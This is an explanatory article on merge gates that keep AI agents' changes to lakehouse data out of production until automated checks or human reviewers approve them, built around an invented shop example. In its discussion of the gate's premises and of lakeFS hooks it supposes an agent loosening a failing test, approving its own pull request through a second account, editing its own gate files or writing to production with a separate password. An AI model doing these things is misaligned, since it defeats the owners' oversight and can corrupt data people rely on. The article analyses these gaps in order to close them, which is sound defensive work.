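# Merge gates for AI agents' changes to production data: automated checks, approval rules and human review

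## What a merge gate for production data is

A merge gate is the set of conditions that a proposed change must meet before a data platform applies it to the data in daily use. Software teams have used merge gates for code for years. Some data platforms now use them for tables too, and their makers say the gates make it safe to let AI programs change a company's data.

### The terms

Production data is the data that applications, reports and customers currently read, such as a web shop's orders or the revenue figures a finance director sees. Much of it is stored in a lakehouse, a platform that keeps tables as files in cloud storage and runs queries and pipelines over them. A pipeline is a chain of transformations that builds new tables from existing ones, so an error in one table spreads to every table further down the chain.

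An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions through tools, such as running code or writing to a table, without a person directing each step. Given a loose instruction like "fix the wrong amounts", it looks at the tables, writes its own queries, runs them, reads the results and tries again.

Platforms with merge gates keep a history of the data. A snapshot is the fixed state of one table at one moment. A commit is a permanent, identified record of the state of all the versioned data at one moment, so anyone can later look up what every table held on, for example, Tuesday at noon. A data branch is a separate line of commits that starts from production data and can change without altering it. ANC's *Basic GitLab Workflow*, a page in a handbook for researchers who share datasets, describes a branch as a separate working version in which to prepare changes. The branch that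 holds production data is called main.

Merging a branch applies its changes to another branch, usually main. The merges discussed here are atomic, which means that all of the branch's changes arrive at once or none do, so readers never see a partial merge. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch, which its author opens so that others can inspect and discuss it first. The term comes from software development. Atlassian's *Pull requests* explains that a developer uses one to tell colleagues that a piece of work is ready for review.

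### One change, from branch to merge

In an invented example, a shop's orders table has 2,000,000 rows. In 40,000 of them the amount is in cents instead of dollars, so a $45 order reads as 4,500. A daily revenue table adds up each day's orders, so its totals are too high. Someone asks an agent to correct the amounts and rebuild the revenue table. The agent's condition for selecting the wrong rows is too broad and matches 52,000, and the agent divides the amount in each by 100. This repairs the 40,000 but ruins 12,000 that were right, so a $1,250 order now reads as $12.50. The mistake is hard to see partly because the table has fewer wrong amounts than before. Revenue, which was too high, is now too low.

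On a platform with a merge gate, none of this happens directly to production data. The agent first opens a branch from main, and the branch starts with exactly the same data. The platform only records a new starting point instead of copying 2,000,000 rows. The agent runs its correction on the branch and rebuilds daily revenue there. The finance team's report keeps reading from main, which still contains the old errors.

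When the agent asks for a merge, the automated checks run. They are usually hooks, which are checks or scripts that the platform runs when an event such as a merge occurs. *Trust, But Verify* (Katz, 2026), a post on the blog of lakeFS, which sells version control for data, lists what such hooks typically contain, namely tests of the table's structure, data-quality tests, comparisons of row counts, and rules specific to the business. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) of Bauplan, which sells a lakehouse, describe the checks more abstractly as a single function, the verifier, which inspects a branch and returns whether it may merge. For the orders table, a verifier might check that there are still 2,000,000 rows, that every amount is positive, and that each day's revenue is within the range of recent months.

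An approval rule specifies who may merge a change and who must approve it. For example, the shop could require someone in finance to approve any change to more than 10,000 orders. A more basic setting, which lakeFS's *Version Data* calls branch protection, blocks direct writes to main, so changes can reach it only through a merge.

If the rules require human review, the agent's proposal becomes a pull request. The reviewer sees a data diff, which lists or summarizes the rows, tables or files that differ between the two branches. lakeFS's *Pull Requests* says reviewers can also query, test and even modify the source branch before the merge. At the shop, a reviewer might sample the 52,000 changed rows and find the order for $12.50.

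If nobody does, the merge goes ahead, and the new orders and revenue tables go live at the same time. If an accountant finds the damage later, an engineer can revert the tables to the commit from before the merge. But reverting also brings back the 40,000 old errors, so somebody has to start again.

Gates differ in how much of this sequence they use. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) describes a design in which the verifier runs first and an engineer gives the final confirmation. Katz allows the reviewer to be "another agent". According to its user documentation, Bauplan lets the agent itself merge once the checks pass.

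### Where the idea came from

Almost every part of the sequence comes from software development. Programmers keep their code in a version control system, most often Git, make changes on branches and propose them through pull requests. A colleague reads the changes (code review), and a server automatically runs the project's tests on them (continuous integration). Makers of data platforms acknowledge the borrowing. The introduction to lakeFS's open-source software, for example, describes a workflow borrowed from software engineering, in which a team brings new data in on an isolated branch, validates it there and merges it into production.

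Data engineers also had their own gate, write-audit-publish, which does not need branches. A job writes new data to a place that no report draws on, audits it there, and publishes it only if the audit succeeds. Moffatt, in *Data Engineering Patterns*, credits Netflix with making the pattern popular. The earliest public statement he names is Michelle Winters's talk at the DataWorks Summit in 2017, "Whoops the Numbers are wrong! Scaling Data Quality @ Netflix". Publishing can mean inserting rows from a staging table into the main one, flipping a flag so that queries include the new rows, or merging a branch where the platform has branches. Moffatt likens the pattern to blue-green deployment, in which a company sets up the new version of an application beside the old one, switches traffic to it, and can switch back.

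*Crisis to Calm*, the QCon San Francisco abstract for another Netflix talk, argues that updating data can affect a running system as much as releasing new code, or more, and so deserves the same automated fault detection. Write-audit-publish was less familiar outside companies like Netflix. When Moffatt asked on Reddit's data engineering forum who used it, 5 people said they did, 10 said they did not, and 96 had never heard of it. The share who used it was higher on LinkedIn, at 29 per cent of 28 votes. These are straw polls, but they suggest that few data teams had any gate at all.

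Apache Iceberg, an open format for lakehouse tables, now has built-in support for the pattern. The Apache Software Foundation's slide deck *Integrated Audits Streamlined* describes the steps: an engineer turns the feature on for a table, runs the usual job under an identifying tag, validates the snapshot with that tag, and then promotes it by changing only metadata. However, an Iceberg snapshot covers only one table, and the shop needs orders and daily revenue to change together. Version control for data makes this possible because each commit covers all the tables.

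Pull requests for data came later still. Katz announced them as a new lakeFS feature in October 2024, for data engineers and data scientists who wanted to review each other's work. Nautobot, which network engineers use to keep records of their equipment, also offers pull requests on its database. Its *Common Workflows* recommends that someone other than the author review each one, but neither case involved an AI agent.

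### Why agents revived it

In a February 2026 post, Katz asks why companies let agents write software but hesitate to let them touch data. He says an agent needs context (what to do), tools (how to do it) and state (the thing it modifies), and that context and tools are improving everywhere but state is not. Programmers solved that problem decades ago with version control, which lets a coding agent work freely on a branch while a human carefully reads the diff. Katz holds that people trust coding agents for this reason, not because those agents are more intelligent. For data, he writes, the usual method is still "deploy and pray". He is describing common practice rather than the limits of the technology, since his own company had by then offered data pull requests for more than a year. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco make much the same diagnosis. They begin by claiming that most enterprises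 do not consider agents trustworthy enough for production data, though they cite no survey for this.

lakeFS (2026) turned the argument into a product on June 10, 2026, under the name lakeFS for Agentic AI. Every agent gets its own branch, which covers tables, unstructured files and metadata together, and credentials that confine it to that branch. Merges into production happen only after validations pass. Each change can carry the agent's identity and the identifier of its run, so that an auditor has one trail to follow. The announcement names Arm, Bosch, Lockheed Martin, NASA, Volvo and the US Department of Energy as organisations that already use the underlying capabilities in production. That is a statement about lakeFS's version control in general, and it leaves open whether any of them lets agents merge. Nor does the company give a figure for harmful changes that its gate has stopped.

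Academic researchers became interested in branches for a different reason, the volume of agents' queries. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how agents send a great many queries, most of them attempts to find out what the data looks like. The paper calls this agentic speculation. An agent that has to find a new crew for a delayed flight would try many hypothetical sets of updates across several databases, keep the best and roll back the rest. At Neon, a database service, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. They don't give a time period, a sample or absolute counts, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

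*Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, predicts a similar shift. A person today might create one branch to test a migration, but future agents will create thousands, compare them and discard nearly all.

The Berkeley and Columbia researchers want branches to give agents room to explore. Liu and colleagues ask for faster forks and rollbacks, and they propose no approval step at the merge. The vendors' gate comes at the end of that process, when one of the many branches is about to become production data. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Bauplan staff and researchers at three American universities, combines the two ideas: agents try several strategies on separate branches, a verifier compares the results, and only one is merged into main.

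### Two things a merge gate is not

Many agent programs ask their user for permission before each action, when it has not yet had any effect. With such a prompt, the user in the shop would see a statement that divides amounts by 100 wherever some condition holds, and would have to guess how many rows the condition matches. At a merge gate, the 52,000 changed rows already exist on the branch, so anyone can count them, sample them and compare them with main before deciding. A prompt also needs a person on hand for as long as the agent works, while lakeFS's launch post, *Agentic AI Will Make or Break on the Data Layer* (Sehringer, 2026), describes agents that work "at machine speed, with no human reviewing each action". However, a prompt can stop an action outside the data platform, such as an e-mail to a customer, which a merge gate does not cover.

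A company keeps backups so that it can recover after a loss, but they don't keep bad changes out. With nightly backups and no gate, the 12,000 wrong amounts go straight into the revenue report and stay there until somebody notices. Backups and gates are easy to confuse because the history that makes branches possible also makes recovery easy. Sheng and colleagues point out that commits in GitLake exist independently of the tables they refer to, so a revert brings back a table that an agent has dropped. But that history depends on the same storage as the data, so if someone deletes the storage, only a copy kept elsewhere will help.

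### The argument in five premises

The case for merge gates rests on the claim that an agent need not be trusted if its changes pass a gate. Tagliabue and Greco took the idea from proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee applied to untrusted software agents in 1998. In proof-carrying code, the party that will run a program states safety conditions in advance, and the party that wrote it supplies evidence that the program meets them. If the evidence holds up, it doesn't matter who wrote the program or why. In Tagliabue and Greco's version, the data owner sets the conditions and the agent supplies the evidence, which is the tables on the branch. They concede that the analogy is loose, since a data verifier is less about formal properties than about whether the tables make sense for the business. They conclude that agents cannot damage production data, and that they can push silent bugs into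 production "no more than humans can".

The claim holds only if five premises are true. In these premises, a harmful write is any change that makes production data wrong, incomplete, exposed or unavailable, whatever the agent intended.

1. Every write goes through the gate.
2. A branch cannot affect production before the merge.
3. The checks or the reviewers recognise harmful writes.
4. The agent cannot alter or approve its own gate.
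5. People can undo whatever slips through.

At the shop, the first premise fails if the agent also holds a password that lets it write to the live orders table, because those changes would bypass even an excellent gate. The second fails if rebuilding daily revenue on the branch also triggers a payment or a message to customers. The third requires a check or a reviewer to catch 12,000 bad corrections among 40,000 good ones. The fourth fails if the agent loosens a failing test on daily revenue or approves its own pull request through a second account.

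The fifth requires more than the old table. By the time the accountant finds the error, new orders have been added to the faulty data, and the finance director may have sent the low revenue figures to the bank. The more of this an engineer can undo, the more errors by the checks and reviewers are tolerable.

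## How branches keep an agent's changes out of production

The second premise, that a branch cannot affect production before the merge, depends on how the platform tracks a table's files. In a lakehouse, a table is a set of files plus a list of the files currently in use. If an agent adds files without changing the list that the finance team's report uses, the report stays the same. In the GitLake paper, Sheng and colleagues build commits, branches and merges on such lists.

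### From snapshots to merges

Bauplan stores its tables in the Apache Iceberg format, which keeps rows in data files that are never edited. To change a row, a program has to read the file that contains it, apply the change and write a new file, as *About Nessie* explains in its introduction to Project Nessie, another version control system for lakehouses. The program then writes a new snapshot of the table, which lists the new files and the old files that are still valid.

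A catalogue, which in Bauplan is a Postgres database, records the current snapshot of each table. If two programs try to replace the same snapshot at once, Iceberg relies on optimistic locking. The catalogue accepts a program's new snapshot only if the one it started from is still current, so the slower program has to try again. Readers see either the old version of the table or the new one, never a mixture.

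Iceberg gives this guarantee for one table at a time. Sheng and colleagues extend it by having the catalogue record a commit in the same operation that installs the new snapshot. The commit lists each table in the lakehouse with its snapshot and points to the previous commit.

A branch is a name that points to a commit, and the name moves forward whenever somebody writes to the branch. For the shop's two tables, the agent's work produces this history:

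| Commit | Orders | Daily revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | The agent opens its branch, so main and the branch both point here |
| 2 | corrected | old | The agent corrects the amounts on its branch |
| 3 | corrected | rebuilt | The agent rebuilds daily revenue on its branch |

After the third commit, the agent's branch points to commit 3 while main still points to commit 1. When the finance team's report queries daily revenue on main, the catalogue looks up commit 1 and returns the old snapshot. The agent's new files are in the same storage, but no snapshot on main lists them.

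Opening the branch added only one entry to the catalogue, but changing data on it takes up storage. If the 2,000,000 orders are in 20 files and the wrong amounts are scattered across all of them, the agent has to rewrite all 20, and the branch then takes up as much space for that table as a full copy would. The branch still saves space on the tables the agent leaves alone, which in a large company are nearly all of them.

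To merge, the catalogue finds the branch's snapshot updates that main lacks and records them in a new commit on main. Both of the shop's tables change in that one commit, and the catalogue does not move or rewrite any data files.

### Pipelines that fail halfway

Commit 2 combines corrected orders with revenue that the pipeline computed from the uncorrected ones. This intermediate state is harmless on the agent's branch. But if the agent ran the same pipeline directly on main and the pipeline ran out of memory after the first table, production would be stuck at commit 2.

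Sheng and colleagues call this a half-written pipeline. Iceberg raises no error, because each table is at a valid snapshot and only the combination is wrong. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that a query joining the two tables may then mix a new version of one with an old version of the other. At the shop, an analyst who adds up Tuesday's orders gets a lower total than the revenue table shows for that day, with no indication of which figure is out of date.

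Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, set out the protocol that Bauplan uses to prevent this. When a person or an agent runs a pipeline on a branch, the platform does the following:

1. It opens a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. It writes all the pipeline's tables to the temporary branch.
3. It runs the data tests and any verifiers there.
4. If nothing has failed, it merges the temporary branch back into the target and deletes it.

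With this protocol, the run that exhausted its memory leaves main at commit 1, so the finance team sees old figures, but the two tables agree. The paper describes this as upgrading a partial failure to a total failure, which is an improvement because everyone can tell that the run did not happen.

An agent can use a target branch other than main, such as "fix-amounts". Each run then opens a temporary branch from "fix-amounts" and merges it back. The merge into main is a separate, later step, when a reviewer can check the changes. An agent with permission to run pipelines directly on main would still get all-or-nothing updates, but they would go live without review as soon as the tests passed. Bauplan's user documentation page *Conflict Management* recommends that only scheduled jobs write to main, and only after a reviewed change to their code.

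The general pattern is older than Bauplan. Project Nessie describes a job that opens a "work" branch, lets many machines commit their parts of the result to it, and merges when all have finished. Apache Iceberg's *Iceberg Nessie Integration* lists multi-table transactions among the features Nessie adds to Iceberg, which supports Bauplan's account of what Iceberg lacks by itself. Bauplan adds automatic branching and merging on every run, so an agent cannot forget either step.

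Databases have offered all-or-nothing updates, called transactions, for decades. A program starts a transaction, makes several changes, and either commits them all or rolls them all back. *BranchBench* (2026), a paper on how well database branching suits agents, explains why a long transaction is a poor substitute for a branch. Databases are designed for short transactions, and a long one forces the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clean up. A transaction also has no lasting name to return to, so a finance employee at the shop who wants to look at the agent's work the next morning needs a branch.

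The protocol adds some work to every run. Sheng and colleagues accept this because computing and storage take up most of the time in a large pipeline, but they acknowledge that the protocol may suit very frequent, small updates less well.

The target can also change between the third step and the fourth. The tests run on the temporary branch, which started from the target as it was when the run began. If someone else merges in the meantime, the result combines both sets of changes, but the tests have checked only the agent's. Whether this matters depends on which combinations the platform refuses to merge.

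### A failed run can still reach production

When a run fails, Bauplan keeps its temporary branch so an engineer can query the faulty tables and find out what went wrong. Sheng and colleagues found that keeping the branch creates a way around the protocol.

They found it with Alloy, a tool for testing designs. The user describes the objects in a system, the operations that can change them and the states that should never occur, and Alloy searches for a sequence of operations that leads to one of those states. Any sequence it finds is possible in the design as described, but it searches only up to a limited size, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists. The small model of the lakehouse starts with main and one commit, and has one operation that changes data. That operation writes a table's new snapshot, records a commit and moves the branch forward. A run applies it to a list of tables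 in order and may fail partway. The model assumes that Iceberg's guarantees for single tables hold.

In the shop, the counterexample begins when an analyst's run writes the corrected orders to a temporary branch and fails before it reaches daily revenue. The platform leaves that branch open. A second agent, whose task is to build a table of customers by country, opens its own branch from it. The agent's pipeline succeeds, and the agent merges its branch into main. Nobody has broken a rule, but the merge also brings in the corrected orders from the failed run without the rebuilt daily revenue. This leaves production in the half-written state that the protocol was meant to prevent.

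So the protocol guarantees that a run does not itself publish part of its output, but part of that output can still reach production in other ways. The paper's larger goal is a lakehouse in which failures are "unrepresentable", meaning that no permitted sequence of operations can produce them, and the counterexample shows that Bauplan's design does not yet achieve this. The paper acknowledges the gap by calling the design "(almost)" correct, and the model's code is published so that others can check it. The counterexample concerns the design, and the paper reports no case of it happening to a customer.

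Hiding the branches of failed runs from everyone would close this route, and Postgres does the equivalent with aborted transactions. But Sheng and colleagues are reluctant to do this because a failed branch can be useful. If the first table is fine and only the code for the second is wrong, an agent could start from the failed branch, fix the code and continue without recomputing the first table. In the later GitLake paper, they suggest that agents should work this way. They also doubt that a ban on opening branches from other branches is the right answer, and they leave the question to future work.

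According to Bauplan's *Transactional pipelines*, the platform still keeps the failed branch and the tables on it. RAT's *Pipeline Execution*, which documents a small data platform built on Nessie, describes almost the same protocol, except that RAT deletes the branch when a run fails. That leaves nothing for a second agent to build on or an engineer to inspect. A compromise would be to let anyone open a branch from a failed run but refuse to merge it into main until somebody has rebuilt the tables that the run never reached. This would allow the repair that Sheng and colleagues want and block the customers-by-country case. Neither paper proposes it, and the platform would have to keep track of which tables each failed run left to be rebuilt.

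### What the branch shares with production

A branch takes little extra storage because it uses the same files as main. Sharing files also means that the catalogue protects production only from programs that go through it. An agent with a password for the underlying storage could delete a file that both branches need, and the orders table on main would lose rows without any merge.

Tagliabue and colleagues argue that ordinary tools often force companies to grant such access. They discuss a pipeline on Amazon's cloud in which each step reads and writes files itself, so an agent that develops it needs access to the files, to the system that runs the code and to a query engine. In Bauplan, a pipeline step is a function that takes tables and returns a table, and the platform does the reading and writing, so the agent's code never needs to handle a file.

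The same design also reduces the risk that work on a branch will set off something outside the data platform. A pipeline step can contain any Python code, including code that sends an e-mail or requests a payment. Bauplan runs each step in its own container with no connection to the public internet, so rebuilding daily revenue on a branch cannot charge a customer's card through an outside payment service. But this covers only code the agent submits to the platform. The agent itself runs elsewhere, and if it has its own e-mail tool, it can write to customers about the wrong amounts before anyone has reviewed them.

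lakeFS and Nessie keep versions of data that other programs process. With either of them, a company has to cut off the network itself wherever it runs its pipelines. The second premise is therefore well supported for the tables, provided that the agent has no other way into the storage. For effects outside the tables it depends on how the company has set up everything around the branch.

### When two branches change the same data

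Agents working in parallel will sometimes change the same thing. A platform can then accept both changes, refuse the second, or let the second replace the first. The choice depends partly on what the platform keeps versions of.

| System | What it versions | When it finds a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Bauplan | Tables | Two branches introduce the same table from different histories |
| lakeFS | Files of any kind | Both sides have changed the same file in different ways, or one has changed it and the other has deleted it |
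| Project Nessie | Tables in a catalogue | Both sides have changed the same table |

When lakeFS merges two branches, it compares both with the merge base, the latest commit they share. If only one branch has changed a file since then, lakeFS takes that branch's version. If both have changed it differently, the merge fails unless whoever is merging has chosen in advance to let the source or the destination win. That choice applies to every conflict in the merge. An agent that merges with the "source-wins" setting would therefore overwrite every conflicting file in production with its own version, including corrections a colleague made an hour earlier.

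lakeFS works with files of any kind and doesn't need to interpret their contents, so it can keep images and documents in the same commit as the tables that refer to them. But if two agents rewrite different files of the same table, the file comparison finds no conflict, even though together they may have entered the same order twice. Conflicts are more likely with some table formats. In *lakefs hudi delta lake merge and merge conflicts*, a question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, alexanoid asked how merging works for Delta Lake, a format similar to Iceberg. The reply was that two branches that change the same Delta table always conflict, because both have changed its log file, and that the user has to give up one set of changes. The answer is old, but it follows from the fact that lakeFS merges whole files.

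Project Nessie's *Transactions* says that Nessie checks for conflicts at the table level. When it finds one, it either refuses the operation or passes it to the table format to see whether the two changes are compatible. In *How Nessie determines if there is a conflict commit*, Nerda (2022) asked the project's mailing list what this meant for more than 40 jobs that all wrote to one table. Ajantha Bhat replied for the project with a minimal example. A table contains the number 42, one branch adds 43, and another adds 44. The first merge succeeds and the second fails, although the two additions are unrelated. The owner of the second branch has to redo the work from the latest main.

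Bhat advised having all the jobs write to the same branch, where Iceberg retries automatically after a collision. That suited Nerda, whose jobs were trusted programs adding rows. It is bad advice for a merge gate, because a reviewer could no longer accept one agent's changes and reject another's. Bhat said in 2022 that the project planned to make merges take the tables' contents into account. A finer comparison is possible if a system can identify each row. Dolt, a database with branches, uses primary keys to match rows across versions, according to DoltHub, the company behind it.

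A merge gate that refuses too much wastes work, and one that accepts too much can damage production. Bauplan gives an example of each. In the first, two users branch from main when it has no table of a certain name, and both create one. The first merge goes through, and the platform refuses the second to protect the first user's work. In the second example, one user merges the table, and the other then opens a branch and writes a table of the same name from a different source, with different columns. The platform treats this as an ordinary update, so it merges the change without a warning and replaces the first user's table.

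At the shop, a marketing agent might build a table of advertising orders and name it "orders". If it opened its branch after the last change to the real orders table, its merge would replace 2,000,000 sales with a list of advertisements. The merge would succeed because a conflict check tests whether two histories are compatible and doesn't assess the quality of the new table. The earlier state would remain in the history. Bauplan's remedy is to give each team its own namespace, which works like a folder, so that two tables can have the same short name. This helps if the teams set up the namespaces beforehand.

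Two branches can conflict even when they change different tables. Suppose one agent corrects only orders while another rebuilds only daily revenue from the orders as they were that morning. No table has changed on both branches, so a rule that compares only the changed tables allows both merges. Production then has corrected orders but revenue based on the old ones, the same mismatch as in commit 2, although no run failed.

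To prevent this, a platform has to check what each branch has read as well as what it has written. Project Nessie can do this at its strictest setting, which records every table that a transaction reads and rejects the write if any of them has changed since. However, most tools that work with Nessie use weaker settings, according to the project. Bauplan records the commit from which each run started, which is some of the information it would need for this check. Sheng and colleagues list a formal study of these settings, known as isolation levels, as future work.

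### Bauplan's production figures

Sheng and colleagues report that creating a branch takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, at a rate of hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. In the company's benchmarks, comparable functions in Snowflake and Databricks, two much larger data platforms, were 100 times slower, and the company's system handled common catalogue requests up to 25 times faster than Nessie.

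All these figures come from Bauplan. The code for the comparison with Snowflake and Databricks is public, so an outsider could repeat it, but the production figures are based on the company's own logs. The paper does not say how many customers they cover or over what period. Its totals are also hard to reconcile. It reports hundreds of thousands of new branches a week but also hundreds of thousands to date, while the same team's January paper already claimed millions. Perhaps one count includes the temporary branches that every run opens and another doesn't. The reported speed is plausible, since creating a branch only adds an entry to a database.

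The paper reports an average of ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts, or 0.01 per cent. At 200,000 merges a week, that would be 20 refusals. Sheng and colleagues say the rate is low because people use code to generate the tables, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at the same time. RAT's *Nessie Branching* gives a similar reason for its own platform, where each pipeline writes to its own table and real conflicts occur only if two runs of the same pipeline overlap.

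The figure shows that agents rarely have to redo a task after a refused merge, but it is much weaker evidence that they don't damage each other's work. The marketing agent's replacement of the orders table would count as a successful merge, and so would the revenue table that another agent rebuilt from old orders. The rate could also rise if companies assign many agents to repair the same few pipelines, because conflicts arise from concurrent changes to code.

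### Undoing a merge

The fifth premise is that people can undo bad changes that reach production. Reverting the tables is easy as long as the old files still exist, because the platform only has to point to them again. lakeFS advertises "instant recovery from errors", and Bauplan has a command that restores a single table to its snapshot in an earlier commit.

If an engineer at the shop restores the orders table but forgets daily revenue, the two tables in production will disagree again. Bauplan recommends a safer sequence for a table that a faulty pipeline has corrupted over several runs. The engineer first finds the last commit in which the table was sound. On a separate branch, the engineer restores the table to that state and uses the corrected pipeline to redo each bad run. One merge then puts the repaired table into production. If the engineer repairs both of the shop's tables on the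 same branch, the merge puts both into production together.

The recipe works only if nobody else writes to the table between the opening of the branch and the merge, a condition that is hard to meet for a table of orders. Suppose the agent's bad correction went live on Monday evening, the accountant noticed on Thursday, and 9,000 new orders came in between. Monday's snapshot doesn't contain them. If the shop still has the raw data for those orders, the engineer can run it through the pipeline again. If not, it is better to leave the table in place, look up the original amounts of the 12,000 damaged orders in the old commit, and write only those back. Somebody still has to work out which rows the agent got wrong.

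A revert also requires that the old files still exist. Keeping every version forever is expensive and may conflict with privacy law, according to Project Nessie, so Nessie removes files that are no longer in use. A company that deletes old files after 30 days cannot return to a commit from two months ago. Privacy law also complicates reverts within those 30 days. If a customer asked the shop on Tuesday to erase her data, restoring Monday's tables brings it back.

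Reverting the table doesn't undo effects outside the data platform. Between Monday and Thursday, a customer may have returned the goods from the $1,250 order and received a refund of $12.50, because the refund system read the amount from the table. Reverting the table doesn't send her the remaining $1,237.50. It also doesn't correct the figures the bank already has, or a spreadsheet a colleague saved on Wednesday. If the finance director cancelled a purchase of stock because sales looked weak, the supplier may have sold the stock to someone else.

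The commit history helps the shop find such consequences by showing when the faulty tables went live and when the engineer replaced them, which narrows the search to three days. Bauplan also ties every run to the commit it started from, so an engineer can list the pipelines that used the bad data and rerun them. That record doesn't include people who looked at a dashboard or downloaded a file, so the shop has to find them in other logs or by asking around.

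How much a company can rely on reverting therefore depends on how quickly people and other systems act on the data. If the revenue table feeds a monthly report and the accountant finds the error in the first week, a revert undoes nearly everything. If a refund system reads the orders table every minute, some of the harm is permanent before anyone reviews the data, so the checks before the merge have to catch the error.

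## Automated checks that run before a merge

The shop's agent has divided 12,000 correct amounts by 100. If these amounts go live, the shop will issue wrong refunds, and reverting the table will not recover all of them. The third premise of the case for merge gates is that checks or reviewers recognise such a change in time. Automated checks come first because a program can read all 2,000,000 rows, which is too many for a reviewer.

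### How a lakeFS hook blocks a merge

In lakeFS, an engineer sets up checks by adding an action file, a short text file, to a folder named "_lakefs_actions" in the same repository as the data. According to lakeFS, the file specifies an event, the branches the rule applies to, and an ordered list of hooks. The shop's file might give the event as "pre-merge" and the branch as main. It might then list separate hooks to test the file formats, columns and amounts, followed by one that alerts an engineer if anything has failed.

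When the agent asks lakeFS to merge its branch, "fix-amounts", into main, the following happens:

1. lakeFS reads the action files on "fix-amounts" and selects those that match the event and the branch.
2. It runs the first hook. If this is a webhook, lakeFS sends a request to a web address, with the names of the repository, the branch and the committer.
3. The service at that address inspects the branch and replies with a status code. Any code in the 200s, the web's range for success, counts as a pass.
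4. lakeFS runs the remaining hooks in order. Once one has failed, it skips the rest, except those that the file tells it to run after a failure, such as the alert.
5. If every hook has passed, lakeFS completes the merge. If any has failed, it aborts the merge and main stays as it was.

Most faults in lakeFS's pre-merge checks block the merge. lakeFS's *Webhooks* explains that a hook fails if the service returns anything other than a success code or exceeds a time limit, which is one minute by default. A crashed service therefore stops every merge it is meant to check. lakeFS also treats an action file it cannot parse as a failed run.

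Two mistakes can let bad changes through. If the engineer types "mian" instead of "main", the file doesn't apply to merges into main, so its checks never run. And because lakeFS uses the status code to decide whether a check passed, a service that returns 200 approves the change even if its reply contains the words "test failed". The engineer can find both mistakes by proposing a deliberately bad change and seeing whether the gate blocks it.

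In *lakeFS Hooks*, Katz explains that lakeFS runs its hooks on the server, so whoever requests a merge cannot skip them, whereas Git's hooks run on the programmer's own computer. However, lakeFS reads the action files from the agent's own branch, so the shop also needs a rule on who may edit them.

lakeFS can run hooks after a merge too, but these cannot block it. A post-merge hook starts when the new commit is already on main, and if it fails, lakeFS leaves the merge in place. The refund system may have read the wrong amounts by then. Post-merge hooks are useful for work that should follow a successful merge, such as notifying other teams or starting the next pipeline.

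### Checks that finish too late

Even a check that starts before the merge can come too late if the platform doesn't wait for its result. lakeFS has three types of hook. A Lua hook is a small script that lakeFS runs itself, which, as Katz explains, saves the engineer from setting up an outside service. The other two are the webhook and the Airflow hook, which starts a job in Airflow, a program for scheduling pipelines. lakeFS waits for Lua hooks and webhooks to finish, but with an Airflow hook, it waits by default only until Airflow has accepted the job.

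Suppose the shop already tests its orders in Airflow every night, and an engineer adds the same job as a pre-merge hook. When the agent asks for a merge, the hook succeeds as soon as Airflow starts the job, and the merge goes ahead within seconds. The job fails ten minutes later, when the orders it tested are already in production.

lakeFS's *Airflow Hooks* lists a setting that prevents this, "wait_for_dag", where DAG is Airflow's word for a workflow. With the setting on, the hook reflects the outcome of the job. It is off by default, and the default limit on the wait is one minute, so for a ten-minute job the engineer has to change both. The default is easy to overlook. Bachar, a user who asked on lakeFS's forum how a series of hooks runs, found that the setting was missing from the first one.

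lakeFS advises against long-running webhooks before a merge, because they delay the merge and lakeFS locks the branch while they run. Quick checks of file names and column types therefore suit a pre-merge hook better than a comparison of 2,000,000 orders with another system. An engineer can run the slow comparison before the agent requests the merge, so that the hook only has to confirm that the comparison passed for the exact commit being merged. If the hook accepts a result for an earlier commit, the agent can change the table after the comparison and still merge.

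### Contracts between the steps of a pipeline

Bauplan puts some of its checks into the pipeline's code as what Sheng and colleagues call typed table contracts. A contract lists a table's columns and the type of data in each. For example, it can specify that "amount" is a decimal number and is never empty. Each step in the pipeline names the contracts for the tables it takes in and the table it returns.

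*Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which was then in beta testing. Bauplan checks a contract at three moments. Suppose an agent renames the column "amount" to "amount_usd" in the shop's orders table, while the step that computes daily revenue still uses the old name.

Before the agent submits anything, an ordinary type checker checks the local Python code without running it and reports obvious mismatches. This doesn't yet work for steps written in SQL.

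When Bauplan plans the run, it compares the contracts of neighbouring steps with each other and with existing tables. For example, if the contract for orders no longer contains "amount" but daily revenue requires it, Bauplan does not start the run.

After a step has run, but before saving its result, Bauplan compares the actual table with its contract. If the agent renamed a column in the code but not in the contract, the mismatch shows up only at this stage, because the plan looked sound. Bauplan can also test for empty values or values outside a fixed list at this point.

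The principle is to surface every error as early as possible. An agent that learns while planning that a column name is wrong can correct it without waiting for a long run to fail. Montana and colleagues, who all work for Bauplan, report that mismatches of this kind have recurred across millions of production jobs. They don't say what share of failures these mismatches caused or how many the new contracts have prevented.

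A contract can also contain a description, such as "amount in US dollars". Bauplan saves the description with the table so that other agents can read it, but the type checks don't compare the description with the values. On the shop's branch, the order that reads 12.50 instead of 1,250 still meets its contract because 12.50 is a valid decimal number.

Montana and colleagues try to address one error of meaning, in which columns in two tables share a name but cover different things. In their example, one table of Titanic passengers includes only first- and second-class tickets and the other includes every class, so an analyst who combines them may leave people out without noticing. They propose recording in the contract which table a column comes from. This helps if a pipeline takes "amount" from the wrong table, but not in the shop's case, where the pipeline takes it from the right one.

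### The verifier and its model

For conditions that depend on the business, Tagliabue and Greco use the verifier, which they write as Branch → bool, where "bool" is the programmer's term for a value that is either true or false. A verifier usually combines several conditions:

V(b) = c₁(b) and c₂(b) and … and cₙ(b)

Here b is the branch, and each c is a condition that the data's owner has chosen, such as "orders has 2,000,000 rows". If any condition is false, V is false and the branch stays out of production. In the prototype, the agent reads logs, changes code and runs the pipeline in an inner loop. When it has an answer, an outer loop runs the verifier.

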